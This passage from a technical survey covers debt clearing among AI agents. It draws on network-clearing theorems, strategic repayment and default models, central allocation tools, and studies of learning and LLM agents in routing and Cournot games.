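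A central allocator would also need authority over payment priorities that contracts have already fixed. Hoefer and Wilhelmi prove that if some agents must pay certain creditors first, computing the best payments is NP-hard even when payments are divisible. In their proof, agents come in pairs. Each agent must pay a large debt to an outsider before it can pay anyone else, and there are only enough credits for one agent in each pair to clear that debt. Choosing which one does so amounts to setting a variable in a logic puzzle to true or false, and a long chain of debts gets paid only if the choices solve the puzzle. The same difficulty could arise among AI agents if their contracts gave a cloud provider first claim on their credits.

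### Payments made one after another

The thresholds work in any order only if all agents pay at the same moment. Sequential payment leads to the smallest clearing state, known as minimal clearing. A loop that no outside cash reaches then never starts, because each agent in it waits for the one before it to pay.

Even agents that hold cash can fail to start a loop of payments. Suppose X and Y have the best thresholds, but each pays its 5 credits to Z before paying 10 to the other. If payments are simultaneous, X and Y each have 15 credits and can make both payments, so total revenue is 40. If payments are sequential, X and Y each spend their 5 credits on Z and have nothing left to start the loop. Total revenue is 20, the same as in the worst equilibrium. The centre must therefore also tell X and Y to pay each other first.

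Sometimes there is no best plan. In an example by Hoefer and Wilhelmi, an agent with 1 credit owes 1 to the first agent of a chain and 1 to an agent in a loop. The table gives the total revenue when the chain and the loop each have ten agents and every debt is 1 credit.

| Sent to the loop | Sent to the chain | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 20.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 20.91 |
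| 0.001 | 0.999 | 20.991 |
| 0 | 1 | 11 |

Any positive amount can clear the whole loop, and a smaller amount leaves more for the chain. Revenue approaches 21 as that amount shrinks but never reaches it, because the loop does not start if it receives nothing. Smaller amounts also take longer, since 0.001 credits must go round the loop 1,000 times.

If credits have a smallest unit, a best plan exists, but Hoefer and Wilhelmi prove that finding it is NP-hard. In their proof, one agent has a single indivisible credit, and the best plan passes it through every other agent exactly once. Finding such a route is another classic hard problem. A strong equilibrium is still easy to compute, but it may not be the best one.

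A platform can calculate beforehand how much debt sequential payment would leave unpaid. Besting and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for the smallest clearing state under any fixed payment plans of the usual kinds. Simulating the payments one by one might never finish, because ever smaller amounts can keep circulating. Their algorithm instead adds the agents' external assets in turn and solves equations for where the credits end up. They also show that, without default costs, any other clearing state differs from the smallest one only by credits circulating in loops. Simultaneous payment can therefore clear more debt, but it leaves every agent's surplus unchanged.

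### Default costs and outside creditors

With default costs, even the best equilibrium can fall far short of the optimum. Kanellopoulos and colleagues study this under their mixed rule of ranked groups. If insolvent agents can use none of their external assets or incoming payments (α = β = 0), they pay nothing, so their rankings have no effect and the price of stability is 1. If they can use a positive fraction of either, the price of stability is unbounded.

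For example, suppose α is one half and β is zero. Agent 1 holds 1 credit, of which it can use half, and owes 1 credit each to agents 2 and 3. Agent 2 owes half a credit to agent 1, and agents 3 and 4 owe each other 100. If agent 1 pays agent 2, it gets half a credit back and total revenue is 2. If it pays agent 3, it gets nothing back, but its payment brings outside money into the loop between agents 3 and 4, and total revenue is 201.5. Agent 1 prefers to pay agent 2, so the network reaches the better outcome only if a centre overrules it.

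The example relies on the rule of proper payments, under which any outside money that reaches a loop can clear it in full. As before, set-off would remove the loss.

A similar conflict arises when agents have outside creditors that they must pay first, which the model represents as negative external assets. In another example from Kanellopoulos and colleagues, agent 1 holds 3 credits. If it pays them to agent 2, agent 2 must pay 2 to an outside creditor and returns 1. If agent 1 pays agent 3 first, nothing comes back, but two debts of size M between agents 3 and 4 clear. Total revenue is 4 in the first case and 2M + 2 in the second. Agent 1 chooses the first because it then has 4 credits instead of 3. Passing the returned credit on to agent 3 does not clear the debts between agents 3 and 4, because agent 3 has an outside creditor too. The price of stability is therefore unbounded even with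 unit-level priorities.

Kanellopoulos and colleagues prove that when agents care only about their surplus, every set of plans is a strong equilibrium, even with default costs and outside creditors. The price of stability is therefore 1. Such agents have no reason either to resist or to follow a central allocator's instructions.

### Weaker central tools

A body that cannot direct individual payments might still require everyone to pay pro rata, which it could do without knowing the network. In the ring, pro-rata payment with set-off gives a total revenue of 6 credits, compared with 2 in the bad equilibrium and 10 at the optimum. Agent 1 receives 1 credit and sends half in each direction, agents 2 to 9 have half a credit each, and agent 10 receives both halves. In other networks, pro-rata payment can lose almost everything, as the earlier three-firm example showed.

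Other tools change the cash or the debts and leave the pro-rata rule in place. *Forgiving Debt in Financial Network Games* (Kanellopoulos, Kyropoulou and Zhou, 2022) studies cash injections and debt cancellation. *Fractional Claims Trades and Donations in Financial Networks* (Hoefer, Huth and Wilhelmi, 2025) studies trades, in which a healthy agent buys all or part of a distressed agent's claim, and donations, in which the healthy agent gives the distressed agent money. The table shows how hard it is to compute the best use of each tool.

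| Tool | Without default costs | With default costs |
|---|---|---|
| Injecting cash from a fixed budget | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Cancelling debts | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Trading one claim | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Donating to several agents | Polynomial time | NP-hard |

An injected credit can pay several debts in turn, so it matters who receives it. In one example with a budget of 1.6 credits, repeatedly giving cash to the agent through whom each credit immediately pays the most debt adds 2.4 credits of payments, while giving the whole budget to a different agent adds 3.2.

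Cancelling a debt can allow a loop of debts to clear. Suppose a debtor has 1 credit and owes 100 to each of two creditors, one of which owes 100 back. Under pro-rata payment, only 3 credits of debt get paid. If the other creditor gives up its claim, the loop clears and payments rise to 200. But that creditor loses the 1 credit it would have received, so it has no reason to volunteer. A central allocator can avoid this loss by having the debtor pay into the loop first. The loop then clears, and the original credit is still available for the other creditor. Payments total 201, and nobody is worse off than under pro-rata payment.

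Forgiving a debt can benefit the creditor itself when default is costly. Suppose a debtor has 10 credits and loses half of them if it defaults. It owes 2 to a creditor and 10 to an intermediary, which owes 10 to the same creditor. The debtor cannot pay 12, so it defaults, and only 5 credits reach the creditor. If the creditor gives up its claim to 2, the debtor stays solvent and the creditor receives 10 through the intermediary. Without the default cost, the creditor would receive 10 whether or not it gave up the claim.

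Trades and donations can help where reordering payments cannot. In an example by Hoefer and colleagues, U owes 4 credits to V but can pay only 2, and V owes 4 to W. W holds 3 credits of its own. U and V each have only one creditor, so central assignment would change nothing.

| W's action | V's assets | W's assets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 |
| Buys V's whole claim on U for 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Buys three quarters of the claim for 3 | 3.5 | 5 |
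| Gives V 2 credits | 4 | 5 |

W gets its money back because V uses it to pay W. Hoefer and colleagues prove that, without default costs, a single trade or donation can never make both parties strictly better off. Among the trades that leave the buyer no worse off, the one that is best for the distressed agent also harms nobody else. So W has no reason to object, but the platform may have to ask it to act.

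### Truthful reporting

These theorems assume that the centre knows the true debts, but maximising total revenue can reward agents for lying about them. The lone creditor that lost out to a chain of eight agents could create eight new agents and report a chain of debts leading through them. Paying the lone creditor would then appear to give a total revenue of 10, against 9 for the genuine chain, so the centre would send it the credit, which would end up with the last of the sham agents. Banks would find this difficult, but the owner of an AI agent can easily create more agents.

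If payments run one after another, a creditor needs only one accomplice to manipulate the allocation. The two report that each owes the other 1,000 credits, so one credit sent to them appears to clear 2,000 credits of debt. Asking both parties to confirm each debt would not help, because both have the same owner.

Agents might also hide claims. The nearest evidence comes from work on debt forgiveness, since a central allocator cannot tell a hidden claim from a cancelled one. Kanellopoulos and colleagues prove that under pro-rata payment, without default costs or cash injections, no creditor gains by giving up a claim while all others keep theirs. With cash injections, creditors can gain by giving up claims to attract the money to themselves. In one network of n agents, the injection would lead to payments of about n/2 credits if every claim stood, but in every equilibrium the agents give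 up so many claims that payments total at most 5.

Hiding a claim is more tempting than cancelling it, because the creditor may be able to collect it later. A platform could prevent hiding by recording every debt when the agents agree to it, but it would also record sham debts.

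## Models in which debtors hold back payment or owe something other than money

An agent may decide to pay late even if a platform has an accurate record of every debt. The clearing game of Bertschinger and colleagues rules this out with a no-fraud constraint, and it has only one clearing, so agents have no later date to save for. An agent that may need credits later in the day has a reason to keep some.

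### Reserves that grow when payments fail to arrive

Hicham El Kaissi's *Strategic Repayment and Latent Fragility in Financial Networks* adds a second date. On the first, each bank decides what fraction of its debts to pay early, and it pays every creditor the same fraction. Before the rest falls due, the bank faces an uncertain need for cash, such as a demand for collateral. Each pound of that need that its reserve doesn't cover costs an amount χ, for example in emergency borrowing. Each pound of debt it defers costs δ, which includes late interest and damage to its reputation. The bank increases its reserve until

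χ × P( need > reserve ) = δ

because another pound in reserve saves χ only if the need exceeds the reserve. If δ is at least as large as χ, the bank holds nothing back.

Missed payments also increase the need the bank expects, since its other lenders may become more cautious. As before, eᵢ is the bank's own cash and Lᵢ its total debts. Write zᵢ for the payments it receives and z̄ᵢ for its total claims. Its best response is to pay

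pᵢ = eᵢ + zᵢ − [ hᵢ + νᵢ ( z̄ᵢ − zᵢ ) ]

but never less than 0 or more than Lᵢ. The square brackets contain the reserve target. The bank wants a reserve of hᵢ when everyone pays, and νᵢ more for each missing pound.

In El Kaissi's numerical example, a bank has 45 in cash, owes 100 and is owed 80, with h about 7.64 and ν about 0.286. The table applies the formula to four levels of receipts.

| Payments received | Cash available | Reserve target | Paid early |
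|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 125 | 7.64 | 100 |
| 65 | 110 | 11.93 | 98.07 |
| 64 | 109 | 12.22 | 96.78 |
| 0 | 45 | 30.54 | 14.46 |

With receipts of 65 pounds, the bank could pay all its debts but withholds 1.93 pounds. If it received one pound less, it would pay 1.29 pounds less, because it would have a pound less cash and also want a larger reserve. In general, a bank that is paying some but not all of its debts pays 1 + ν pounds less for each pound it doesn't receive.

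These cuts can spread through a network even if it has only one equilibrium. In an example with six banks, 3.6% of debt goes unpaid at the early date if every bank pays all it can, and 12.7% if banks keep reserves. Just over half the increase is money that banks could have paid. The rest is money they didn't have because other banks had withheld it.

### Full payment and a freeze in the same network

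Full early payment is an equilibrium if every bank can pay all its debts and still have its normal reserve when the others pay:

eᵢ + z̄ᵢ ≥ Lᵢ + hᵢ

A complete freeze, in which nobody pays anything early, is an equilibrium if no bank has more cash than the reserve it wants when nothing arrives:

eᵢ ≤ hᵢ + νᵢ z̄ᵢ

Both conditions can hold at once. Suppose two agents owe each other 80 credits, each owes another 20 to an outside creditor, and both have the same h and ν as the bank in the table. Full payment and a complete freeze are both equilibria if each agent holds between 27.64 and 30.54 credits. With 29 credits, an agent that expects full payment from the other will have 109, so it pays its debts of 100 and keeps 9. An agent that expects nothing wants a reserve of 30.54, so it keeps all 29.

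This freeze does not depend on the order of payment. If both agents paid out whatever they had, they would clear all their debts by sending credits back and forth. The freeze also differs from gridlock, which *Balancing the Payment System* (2020) describes as payments that can settle together but not one at a time. Set-off would still end the freeze, because once the two debts of 80 cancel, each agent owes only 20 and no longer depends on the other. If its normal reserve target is still 7.64, each can pay the 20 out of its 29 credits.

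In El Kaissi's main example, four banks have a total of £255 million due one morning. Dealer 1 owes £100 million to Dealer 2, which owes £95 million back, and both have smaller debts elsewhere. A correspondent bank pays £10 million to Dealer 1 whatever the others do. A client bank owes £20 million but has only £12 million unless Dealer 2 pays it. The table shows the dealers' positions in millions of pounds.

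| | Debts | Cash if both pay | Reserve target if both pay | Cash if neither pays | Reserve target if neither pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer 1 | 115 | 127 | 7.64 | 32 | 34.84 |
| Dealer 2 | 110 | 132 | 11.45 | 32 | 40.09 |

If the dealers expect each other to pay, all £255 million arrives on time. If each expects nothing from the other, both keep all their cash. The only payments that morning are £10 million from the correspondent and £12 million from the client, so £233 million is late. By the next morning the banks have enough cash from other sources to pay everything, plus £23,300 in late interest, so a record of final defaults would not show the freeze. The network and balances are hypothetical, and the example shows only that such a freeze is possible.

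A third equilibrium, in which each dealer pays about 42% of its debts, is a tipping point. If the dealers keep adjusting to each other's expected payments, they end in the freeze when both start by expecting less than this and in full payment when both start by expecting more.

A central body could tell both dealers to pay. Neither would gain by disobeying if the other obeyed, and no bank would be worse off than in the freeze. But a dealer that doubted the other would still keep its cash. El Kaissi calculates what would make full payment the only equilibrium:

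- raising Dealer 1's late charge from 1 basis point (a hundredth of 1%) to just over 1.14
- promising to buy just over 5.5% of each dealer's overdue claims at face value
- giving Dealer 1 just over £10.07 million in cash
- advancing just over £7.83 million of what Dealer 2 owes Dealer 1

The first two cost nothing if the dealers then pay on time, but the dealers must believe that the central body would carry them out. The effect of the third depends on who receives the money. An injection of £10.25 million restores full payment if it goes to Dealer 1, but if it goes to Dealer 2, it raises total payments only to £24.4 million in the worst equilibrium.

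A central body can check the conditions for full payment and a complete freeze without knowing who owes whom, because they depend only on each bank's totals, cash and reserve parameters. Partial freezes are harder to detect. The four-bank network does not meet the condition for a complete freeze, because the correspondent always pays, yet 91% of payments can be late. *Strategic Repayment on Graphons* (El Kaissi, 2026) examines what can be inferred when only the totals are known. Graphons are continuous descriptions of very large networks, but the paper also includes an example with four banks. In that example, the banks' totals are fixed, but the share of debt repaid early in the worst equilibrium ranges from 50% to 100%, depending on who owes whom. A platform that sees its agents' balances but not their private contracts could therefore rule out a complete freeze and still miss a large partial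 one.

### Debtors that choose to default

El Kaissi's banks delay payments but never gain by defaulting in the end. Allouch, Jalloul and Duncan (2021), in *Strategic Default in Financial Networks*, study debtors that can take their money out before their debts fall due. An agent has z credits in the first period and can save them at an interest rate r. Suppose it would have to pay τ out of its savings to avoid default in the second period. If it saves and pays, it ends up with (1 + r)z − τ. If it takes the money out and defaults, it has z. It therefore pays only if

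rz ≥ τ

At 10% interest, an agent with 100 credits would default rather than give up 11 credits. An owner who can withdraw credits from an AI agent's account before the agent's debts fall due has a similar choice. Only experiments can show whether LLM agents hoard credits or break contracts in this way.

The amount an agent must find depends on whether its debtors pay, so there can be several equilibria, but only if the network has loops of debt. One example with five agents has three equilibria, in which all five pay, only agents 4 and 5 pay, or nobody pays. Allouch and colleagues then introduce a central counterparty, which stands between all debtors and creditors and replaces each agent's debts and claims with a single net balance. Interest is 10% and every agent receives 3 credits in the second period, so an agent will contribute at most 3 plus a tenth of its first-period credits.

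| Agent | First-period credits | Most it will contribute | Net debt to the counterparty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 5.2 | 5 |
| 2 | 22 | 5.2 | 5 |
| 3 | 75 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 4 | 170 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 100 | 13 | 10 |

Every agent now pays, whatever it expects of the others. Allouch and colleagues prove that a central counterparty can always achieve the best equilibrium this way without adding money. It cannot prevent defaults that would occur even in that equilibrium. A central counterparty removes the loops of debt, whereas central assignment sets whom agents pay first.

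### Credits, compute time and tasks as debts

The clearing theorems rely on some properties of money: a debtor can pay part of a debt, a creditor can use the payment to settle its own debts, and one unit is as good as another. The table compares three things that AI agents might owe one another. The comparison is an inference from the models' assumptions, not a result from any of the papers.

| | Transferable credits | Compute time | Delegated task |
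|---|---|---|---|
| Part-payment | Yes | Yes | Usually impossible |
| Storage for later use | Yes | No | Depends on the task |
| Use by the creditor to pay others | Yes | Only if they accept the same hours | Rarely |
| Set-off | Direct | Only between equivalent hours | Only after pricing |

Credits fit the theorems well. *Atomic Common-Day Invoice Clearing under Causal Daily Scheduling* (Esteva de la Rosa and Madugula, 2026) describes two ways to simplify invoices. Set-off takes the same amount off every debt in a loop. The other method shortens a chain. If A owes 50 credits to B and B owes 30 to C, A can pay 30 straight to C and still owe 20 to B. Both work because credits are interchangeable. But credits keep their value, so an agent that expects to need them later has a reason to hold them back, as El Kaissi's banks do.

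**Compute time.** Processor time is divisible, but an unused hour is lost. Agents therefore have less reason to hoard it, since an hour kept back this morning can't be used for a job this afternoon, but delay does more damage. The banks in El Kaissi's illustration could pay the £233 million a day late because the cash they had kept was still good the next morning and more had come in from other sources. If they had owed processor time instead, the hours they kept back would have been lost.

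*Payment Scheduling in the Interval Debt Model* (Friedetzky, Kutner and colleagues, 2024) gives each debt a period in which the debtor may pay it. In one example, bank v has €20 and must pay €25 at time 2. Bank u owes v €20 and may pay at any time from 1 to 3. If u waits until time 3, v defaults, although u has kept to its contract. A central scheduler could prevent this by having u pay at least €5 by time 2.

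If debtors can pay any fraction of a debt at a time, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a schedule that pays every debt on time, if one exists. This should also hold for debts of compute time, because the rule that unused hours disappear adds only another linear constraint. But Friedetzky and colleagues prove that when some defaults are unavoidable, minimising the number of bankruptcies is NP-complete even with fractional payments.

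**Tasks that are worthless unless finished.** An agent that owes a 5-hour task and has 4 hours left cannot deliver four fifths of the task. The agent may therefore be insolvent and still have unused resources, which the clearing game does not allow. This also makes central allocation harder, for example when a platform has 10 spare hours to give to agents that cannot finish their tasks.

| Task | Extra hours needed | Value when finished | Value per hour |
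|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 1.20 |

If partly finished work had proportionate value, the platform could start with the highest value per hour. It would finish task 1, spend the other 4 hours on task 2 and gain 12.8. If unfinished work is worthless, the same rule gains only 8 and wastes 4 hours, whereas finishing tasks 2 and 3 gains 12. So the platform has to compare combinations of tasks, and with 40 tasks there are more than a trillion.

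*Optimal Monitoring and Mitigation of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2014) uses the knapsack problem to prove that planning a central rescue is NP-hard when debtors must pay in full or not at all. Friedetzky and colleagues prove that when such all-or-nothing debts also have deadlines, finding a payment schedule without defaults is NP-complete, even with only four participants.

*An optimization algorithm for the clearing of interbank payments* (2006) shows that a related problem, clearing payments between banks with limited money, is non-approximable, so under standard assumptions no fast method can guarantee a result close to the best one. Practical cases can be much easier. The 2006 paper's fast method found high-quality solutions in tests, and the 2014 paper reports solving rescue problems about the size of the US banking system in a few seconds on a personal computer. A platform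 with a few thousand tasks might therefore find good enough solutions, although the theorems don't guarantee it.

**Passing tasks on.** *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for clearing obligations between AI agents, describes how the Agent2Agent protocol lets an agent delegate part of a task to another agent, which can delegate in turn. Delegation changes who does the work but not who receives it. A payment can circulate only if the creditor can use it to pay its own debts. If A translates a document for B, B cannot use the translation to pay C for a code review. B could ask A to review C's code instead of translating, but A would need the right skills, and B and C would both have to agree. Delegation also makes it unclear who is responsible if the work fails, a question for which *RAILS* finds "no canonical answer today".

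When agents owe one another different tasks in a loop, there is no common amount to subtract. Suppose A owes B a translation, B owes C a code review, and C owes A a cleaned dataset. Set-off becomes possible if the three agree that these are worth 20, 30 and 40 credits. Subtracting 20 from each debt leaves B owing C 10 credits and C owing A 20, but nobody has done any of the work. A is owed 20 credits and no longer has to do the translation, which is a fair exchange only if it can buy the dataset elsewhere for about 40. If no other agent can clean the data in time, A goes without work it needed. Set-off between money debts avoids this problem because each agent ends up exactly as if everyone had paid.

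A market price can supply the common unit. *Obligations with Physical Delivery in a Multi-Layered Financial Network* (Feinstein, 2017) models debts that must be paid in particular assets, such as specific currencies. If prices are fixed, the model reduces to ordinary clearing in a common unit. If the debtors' own purchases move prices, there can be several outcomes. The same could happen if many agents had to buy processor time for the same hour.

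Some clearing results hold without a common unit. In *Clearing Sections of Lattice Liability Networks*, Ghrist, Gould and colleagues (2025) allow each participant to turn what it receives into something different, as a factory turns materials into goods. They prove that a clearing state always exists if receiving more never makes a participant deliver less, but there may be several. Suppose A needs C's cleaned dataset to translate, B needs A's translation to do the review, and C needs B's review to clean the data. There is then one clearing state in which all three deliver and another in which none do. Since each has to wait for another to finish, none of them can start. Set-off would only cancel the jobs, so a central body would have to give one agent its missing input from outside the loop.

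## Whether learning agents reach the bad equilibria

The price of anarchy describes the worst equilibrium in a network, which the agents may never reach. AI agents that trade with one another daily can try different orders of payment, see how many credits come back, and adjust. Whether this takes them out of a bad equilibrium depends on how many agents must change their plans together and whether each gains from the change.

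### Regret and the price of total anarchy

Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008), in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, drop the assumption that agents play an equilibrium and assume only that they have little regret. An agent's regret is the difference between what the best single plan would have earned it on average, judged with hindsight, and what it actually earned. Write uᵢ(aᵗ) for agent i's assets in round t, when the agents' plans are aᵗ. Over T rounds,

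regretᵢ = max_b (1/T) Σₜ uᵢ( b, aᵗ₋ᵢ ) − (1/T) Σₜ uᵢ( aᵗ )

where (b, aᵗ₋ᵢ) means that agent i uses plan b and the others do what they did in round t. The price of total anarchy is the best achievable welfare divided by the lowest average welfare that agents with vanishing regret can produce. Nobody has any regret in a Nash equilibrium, so this price is never below the price of anarchy.

Blum and colleagues prove that the two prices are equal in several kinds of game. In one, k sellers each choose a place on a network, and welfare is the sales of the least successful seller. Both prices are (2k − 2)/k, which is always below 2, and the bound holds even if the sellers keep moving and never settle.

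The clearing game has no such guarantee, because its price of anarchy is already unbounded. When the two agents without credits that owe each other 1 both rank their outside creditors first, neither can receive anything by changing only its own plan. Both therefore have zero regret however long they play this way, and total revenue stays at 0.

An agent's regret in this game is the fraction of rounds in which its partner ranked it first and it did not rank its partner first. Suppose agent A ranks agent B first in a tenth of the rounds, chosen at random. If B never ranks A first, B's regret is 0.1. B cannot predict which rounds these will be, so it can remove the regret only by ranking A first nearly all the time, which does not lower its payoff. A guarantee of low regret therefore allows the bad outcome only as long as neither agent experiments.

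Regret can also be measured in networks that have no equilibrium in fixed plans, such as the one in which P and Q keep switching between paying H first and not. If they spend equal time on each of the four combinations, P averages 4 credits and Q averages 3. Each would have averaged the same by keeping to either of its plans throughout, so neither has any regret, and low-regret agents could repeat this cycle indefinitely. Together they average 7 credits, compared with 8 if both always paid H first.

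Keeping regret low may be impractical in large networks. Blum and colleagues point to simple methods for agents with few possible plans, and to others that handle many plans but require computing best replies, which is hard in the clearing game.

### Exploration and the length of the loop

Suppose d agents form a loop of debts, each of them also owes an outside creditor, and nobody holds any credits. With set-off, the loop clears only if all d agents rank it first. If each agent picks one of its two possible first payments at random, the probability that the loop closes is

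(1/2)ᵈ = 2⁻ᵈ

which is 1/4 for two agents and 1/1,024 for ten. Agents with a single creditor do not count towards d, because they always pay into the loop. Additional creditors make success much rarer. With five possible first payments each, ten agents would close the loop about once in 9.8 million rounds.

Agents that habitually pay outside creditors need longer still. Many learning programs use an ε-greedy rule, which picks a plan at random in a fraction ε of rounds and otherwise follows the plan with the best results so far. If ε is 0.1 and there are two plans, an agent departs from its habit in 5% of rounds. The table shows how often the loop closes when agents choose at random, when they habitually pay outsiders, and when they have all learned to pay into the loop but still experiment.

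| Agents with a choice | Random choice | Habit of paying outsiders | Habit of paying into the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 400 | 90% of rounds |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 3.2 million | 77% of rounds |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 in 10 trillion | 60% of rounds |

Closing the loop once can be enough for its members to learn to rank it first, because each receives a credit and paying an outsider has never brought any of them one. This is harder to learn if an agent's receipts also vary for other reasons, because one extra credit may look like chance. The last column shows the loss from continued experimentation, which arises because in a long loop some agent is often trying something else. Agents therefore do best if they experiment a lot at first and less later.

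Agents may have few rounds to learn from. The order in which an agent plans to pay its creditors matters only when it cannot pay them all in full, so agents can learn about payment orders only then. If ten agents were all short of credits on the same one day in a hundred, 1,024 attempts would take about 280 years. Owners could train their agents in simulation instead, but the owners would need a good idea of the network in which the agents will later operate.

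### When the deciding agent gains nothing

In the ring of ten, only agent 1 has a choice, so it will find the long loop as soon as it experiments. But it has no reason to keep choosing that loop, because it receives 1 credit whichever loop clears. Its regret is zero under both plans, however much it explores.

The outcome then depends on how agent 1 breaks ties. If it chooses at random in every round, the ring's average revenue is 6. An ε-greedy agent that starts with no experience tends to keep whichever order it tries first, because it repeats that order most often and its estimate of that order's reward rises fastest. About half of such rings would settle at a revenue of 2 and the other half at 10. In the version with debts of 100 and 101, accurate learning does harm if agent 1 must pay whole debts, because agent 1 learns to prefer the short loop.

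An indifferent agent can also move a network out of a bad equilibrium. In the 17-agent example, revenue is 5 if agents 2 to 5 all rank the ring first, and no group can switch in a way that benefits every member. But agent 5 loses nothing by paying its side path first, even if the other three keep their plans. Its payment returns to agent 4, which then has 2 credits and can pay both its own side path and the ring. The same happens to agents 3 and 2, all four side loops clear, and revenue rises to 20.

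If these four agents choose at random, average revenue is about 15.6, and revenue falls to 5 in only one round out of eight. The bound for strong equilibria still holds, but in this network agents without fixed habits would usually do much better than the worst case.

### Joint switches

Agents that experiment separately are slow to close a long loop, because all its members have to try to close it in the same round. Bertschinger and colleagues call the effort "inherently coalitional". The joint switches that Hoefer and Wilhelmi describe avoid this problem.

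Each switch begins with a loop in which every debt is at least partly unpaid. The loop's members first set their thresholds to what they currently pay each creditor, which leaves all payments unchanged. Each member then raises the threshold on its debt in the loop by δ, the smallest unpaid amount on any debt in that loop. An extra δ can now flow around the loop, so every member gains at least δ and at least one more debt is paid in full. The agents therefore need at most one switch per debt to reach a strong equilibrium.

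X and Y need one switch when δ is 10. A loop of ten agents without credits also needs one switch, whereas random choice takes about a thousand rounds.

The theorem shows that this path exists, but does not show that learning agents would take it. Someone has to find the loop, which requires knowing which debts are unpaid, and all its members must then change their plans at the same moment. A platform could search for such loops and announce them, leaving each agent free to accept or refuse. Agents that learn only from their own receipts would have to make the same switch by chance.

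If payments run one after another, a joint switch can succeed only if at least one member of the group already has credits. X and Y could still escape their bad equilibrium, but two agents with no credits could not. Hoefer and Wilhelmi prove that the number of switches remains polynomial under sequential payment for a wide range of plans, including ranked and pro-rata payment with thresholds.

### Learners in neighbouring games

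No published study appears to have had reinforcement learners or LLM agents play the clearing game, in which each debtor chooses whom to pay first. The closest studies differ from this setup either in who learns or in what they learn.

*Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks* (Detering, Grell and Meyer-Brandis, 2026) trains a regulator that decides at each step how much capital to inject and how to divide it among the banks. The debtors choose nothing, since an extended Eisenberg-Noe calculation determines the payments. In the paper's networks of 200 banks, about 92% of banks end up insolvent if the regulator does nothing. The learned policy outperforms standard neural networks, but its limit shows in a small test network where two banks occupy identical positions and only giving the whole budget to one of them can stop a collapse. A policy that must treat identical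 banks identically cannot do this unless it chooses between them at random.

In *A competitive multi-agent model of interbank payment systems* (2007), simulated banks learn how much liquidity to hold for their payments. Their payoffs come from a settlement algorithm, which makes the equilibria too complicated to calculate in advance. The simulation therefore runs until the banks' behaviour settles, and the paper infers that the points where it settles are equilibria. The same method would suit the clearing game, where equilibria can be hard to calculate and the practical question is which ones learners reach.

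Games with known equilibria allow a more direct test. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, simulate 200 commuters as Q-learners, programs that keep a running estimate of how good each route is. The commuters follow an ε-greedy rule and experiment less as time goes on. Michailidis and colleagues define the price of learning at time t as

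price of learning(t) = expected total cost of current behaviour / lowest possible total cost

so a value of 1 means no loss. Unlike the price of anarchy, it covers the whole period in which agents are still adapting. Each experiment lasted 10,000 steps, and the researchers repeated it 40 times.

One of their networks is a version of Braess's paradox, in which adding a free shortcut slows everyone down because they all crowd onto the same roads. The lowest total cost is 300 and the equilibrium cost is 400, a price of anarchy of 1.33. Commuters who all learned at the same rate settled at a cost between the two, so they avoided part of the equilibrium loss because they learned imperfectly.

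Learning had the opposite effect in a simplified model of the Amsterdam metro, where the equilibrium is already optimal. Costs rose well above the optimum at first, and commuters with equal learning rates needed many rounds to bring them down. When passengers from one side of the city learned up to five times as fast as those from the other, costs stayed above the optimum for thousands of steps. With a hypothetical new line added, some of these mixed populations never reached the optimum.

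The game between X and Y has features of both networks. Its best outcome is an equilibrium, as in the metro, so once the agents reach it, further experimenting can only reduce revenue. But the game also has a bad equilibrium, which experimenting helps the agents leave. A price of learning for the clearing game would therefore have to measure revenue over time, because the same exploration rate can raise revenue early on and reduce it later.

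In the Braess network, faster learners kept a lasting advantage in travel time, although the total loss was about the same as when all agents learned at the same rate. If this carries over to payments, agents with better training could collect a larger share of what they are owed than others do, even when total revenue looks good.

### LLM agents and the wording of their prompts

An LLM agent usually learns about earlier rounds from a written description, and the form of that description can determine whether the agent plays the equilibrium. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing Games*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 agents built on GPT-4o choose routes for 40 rounds. The routes were an upper road, a lower road and a bridge route that combines the congested halves of both. If the agents split evenly between the upper and lower roads, each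 has a travel cost of 300. A single agent never does worse by taking the bridge, so in equilibrium all 18 take it, and each has a travel cost of 360.

Agents saw the same history described in one of eight ways. Each description gave the full chat or a summary, the agent's payoffs or its regret, and everyone's choices or only the agent's own. The table shows the average number of agents on the bridge route.

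| Information about past rounds | Full chat | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, everyone's choices | 4.74 | 10.88 |
| Payoffs, own choices only | 8.25 | 15.90 |
| Regret, everyone's choices | 9.90 | 17.36 |
| Regret, own choices only | 17.52 | 17.71 |

The rules and costs were identical in all eight versions. For comparison, human players in an earlier laboratory experiment averaged 14.82, and two standard no-regret algorithms averaged just under 14. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current models, but a range from 4.74 to 17.71 is a good reason not to draw conclusions from any single prompt.

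Playing closer to the equilibrium hurt the agents in this network but helped them in a second network without the bridge, where the equilibrium is an even split that costs each agent only 300. In that second network, agents that read the full chat tended to crowd onto one road, with only about 15% taking the emptier one, compared with about 40% of agents that read summaries.

Reporting regret might therefore help X and Y. Like the bridge route, paying each other first never leaves an individual agent worse off, but for X and Y it is also the best outcome. If Y tried it while X still paid Z first, X would see from a regret report that it had missed out on 5 credits. Agent 1 in the ring, however, would always see a regret of 0.

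Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, report that agents built on Gemini Pro can move away from a Nash equilibrium towards a better outcome. In one of their games, a form of Cournot competition, each agent chooses a quantity x and earns x × (15 − total quantity). With two agents, each chooses 5 in equilibrium and earns 25. If both choose 3.75, each earns about 28.1.

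One agent began by cutting its quantity to 4, which reduced its own payoff to 24 and raised the other's to 30. The other then cut its quantity too, and by round 5 both chose 3.75. Cooperation faded towards the end of the game, when an agent had little future payoff to lose. It chose 4.5 in round 9 and 5.25 in the final round.

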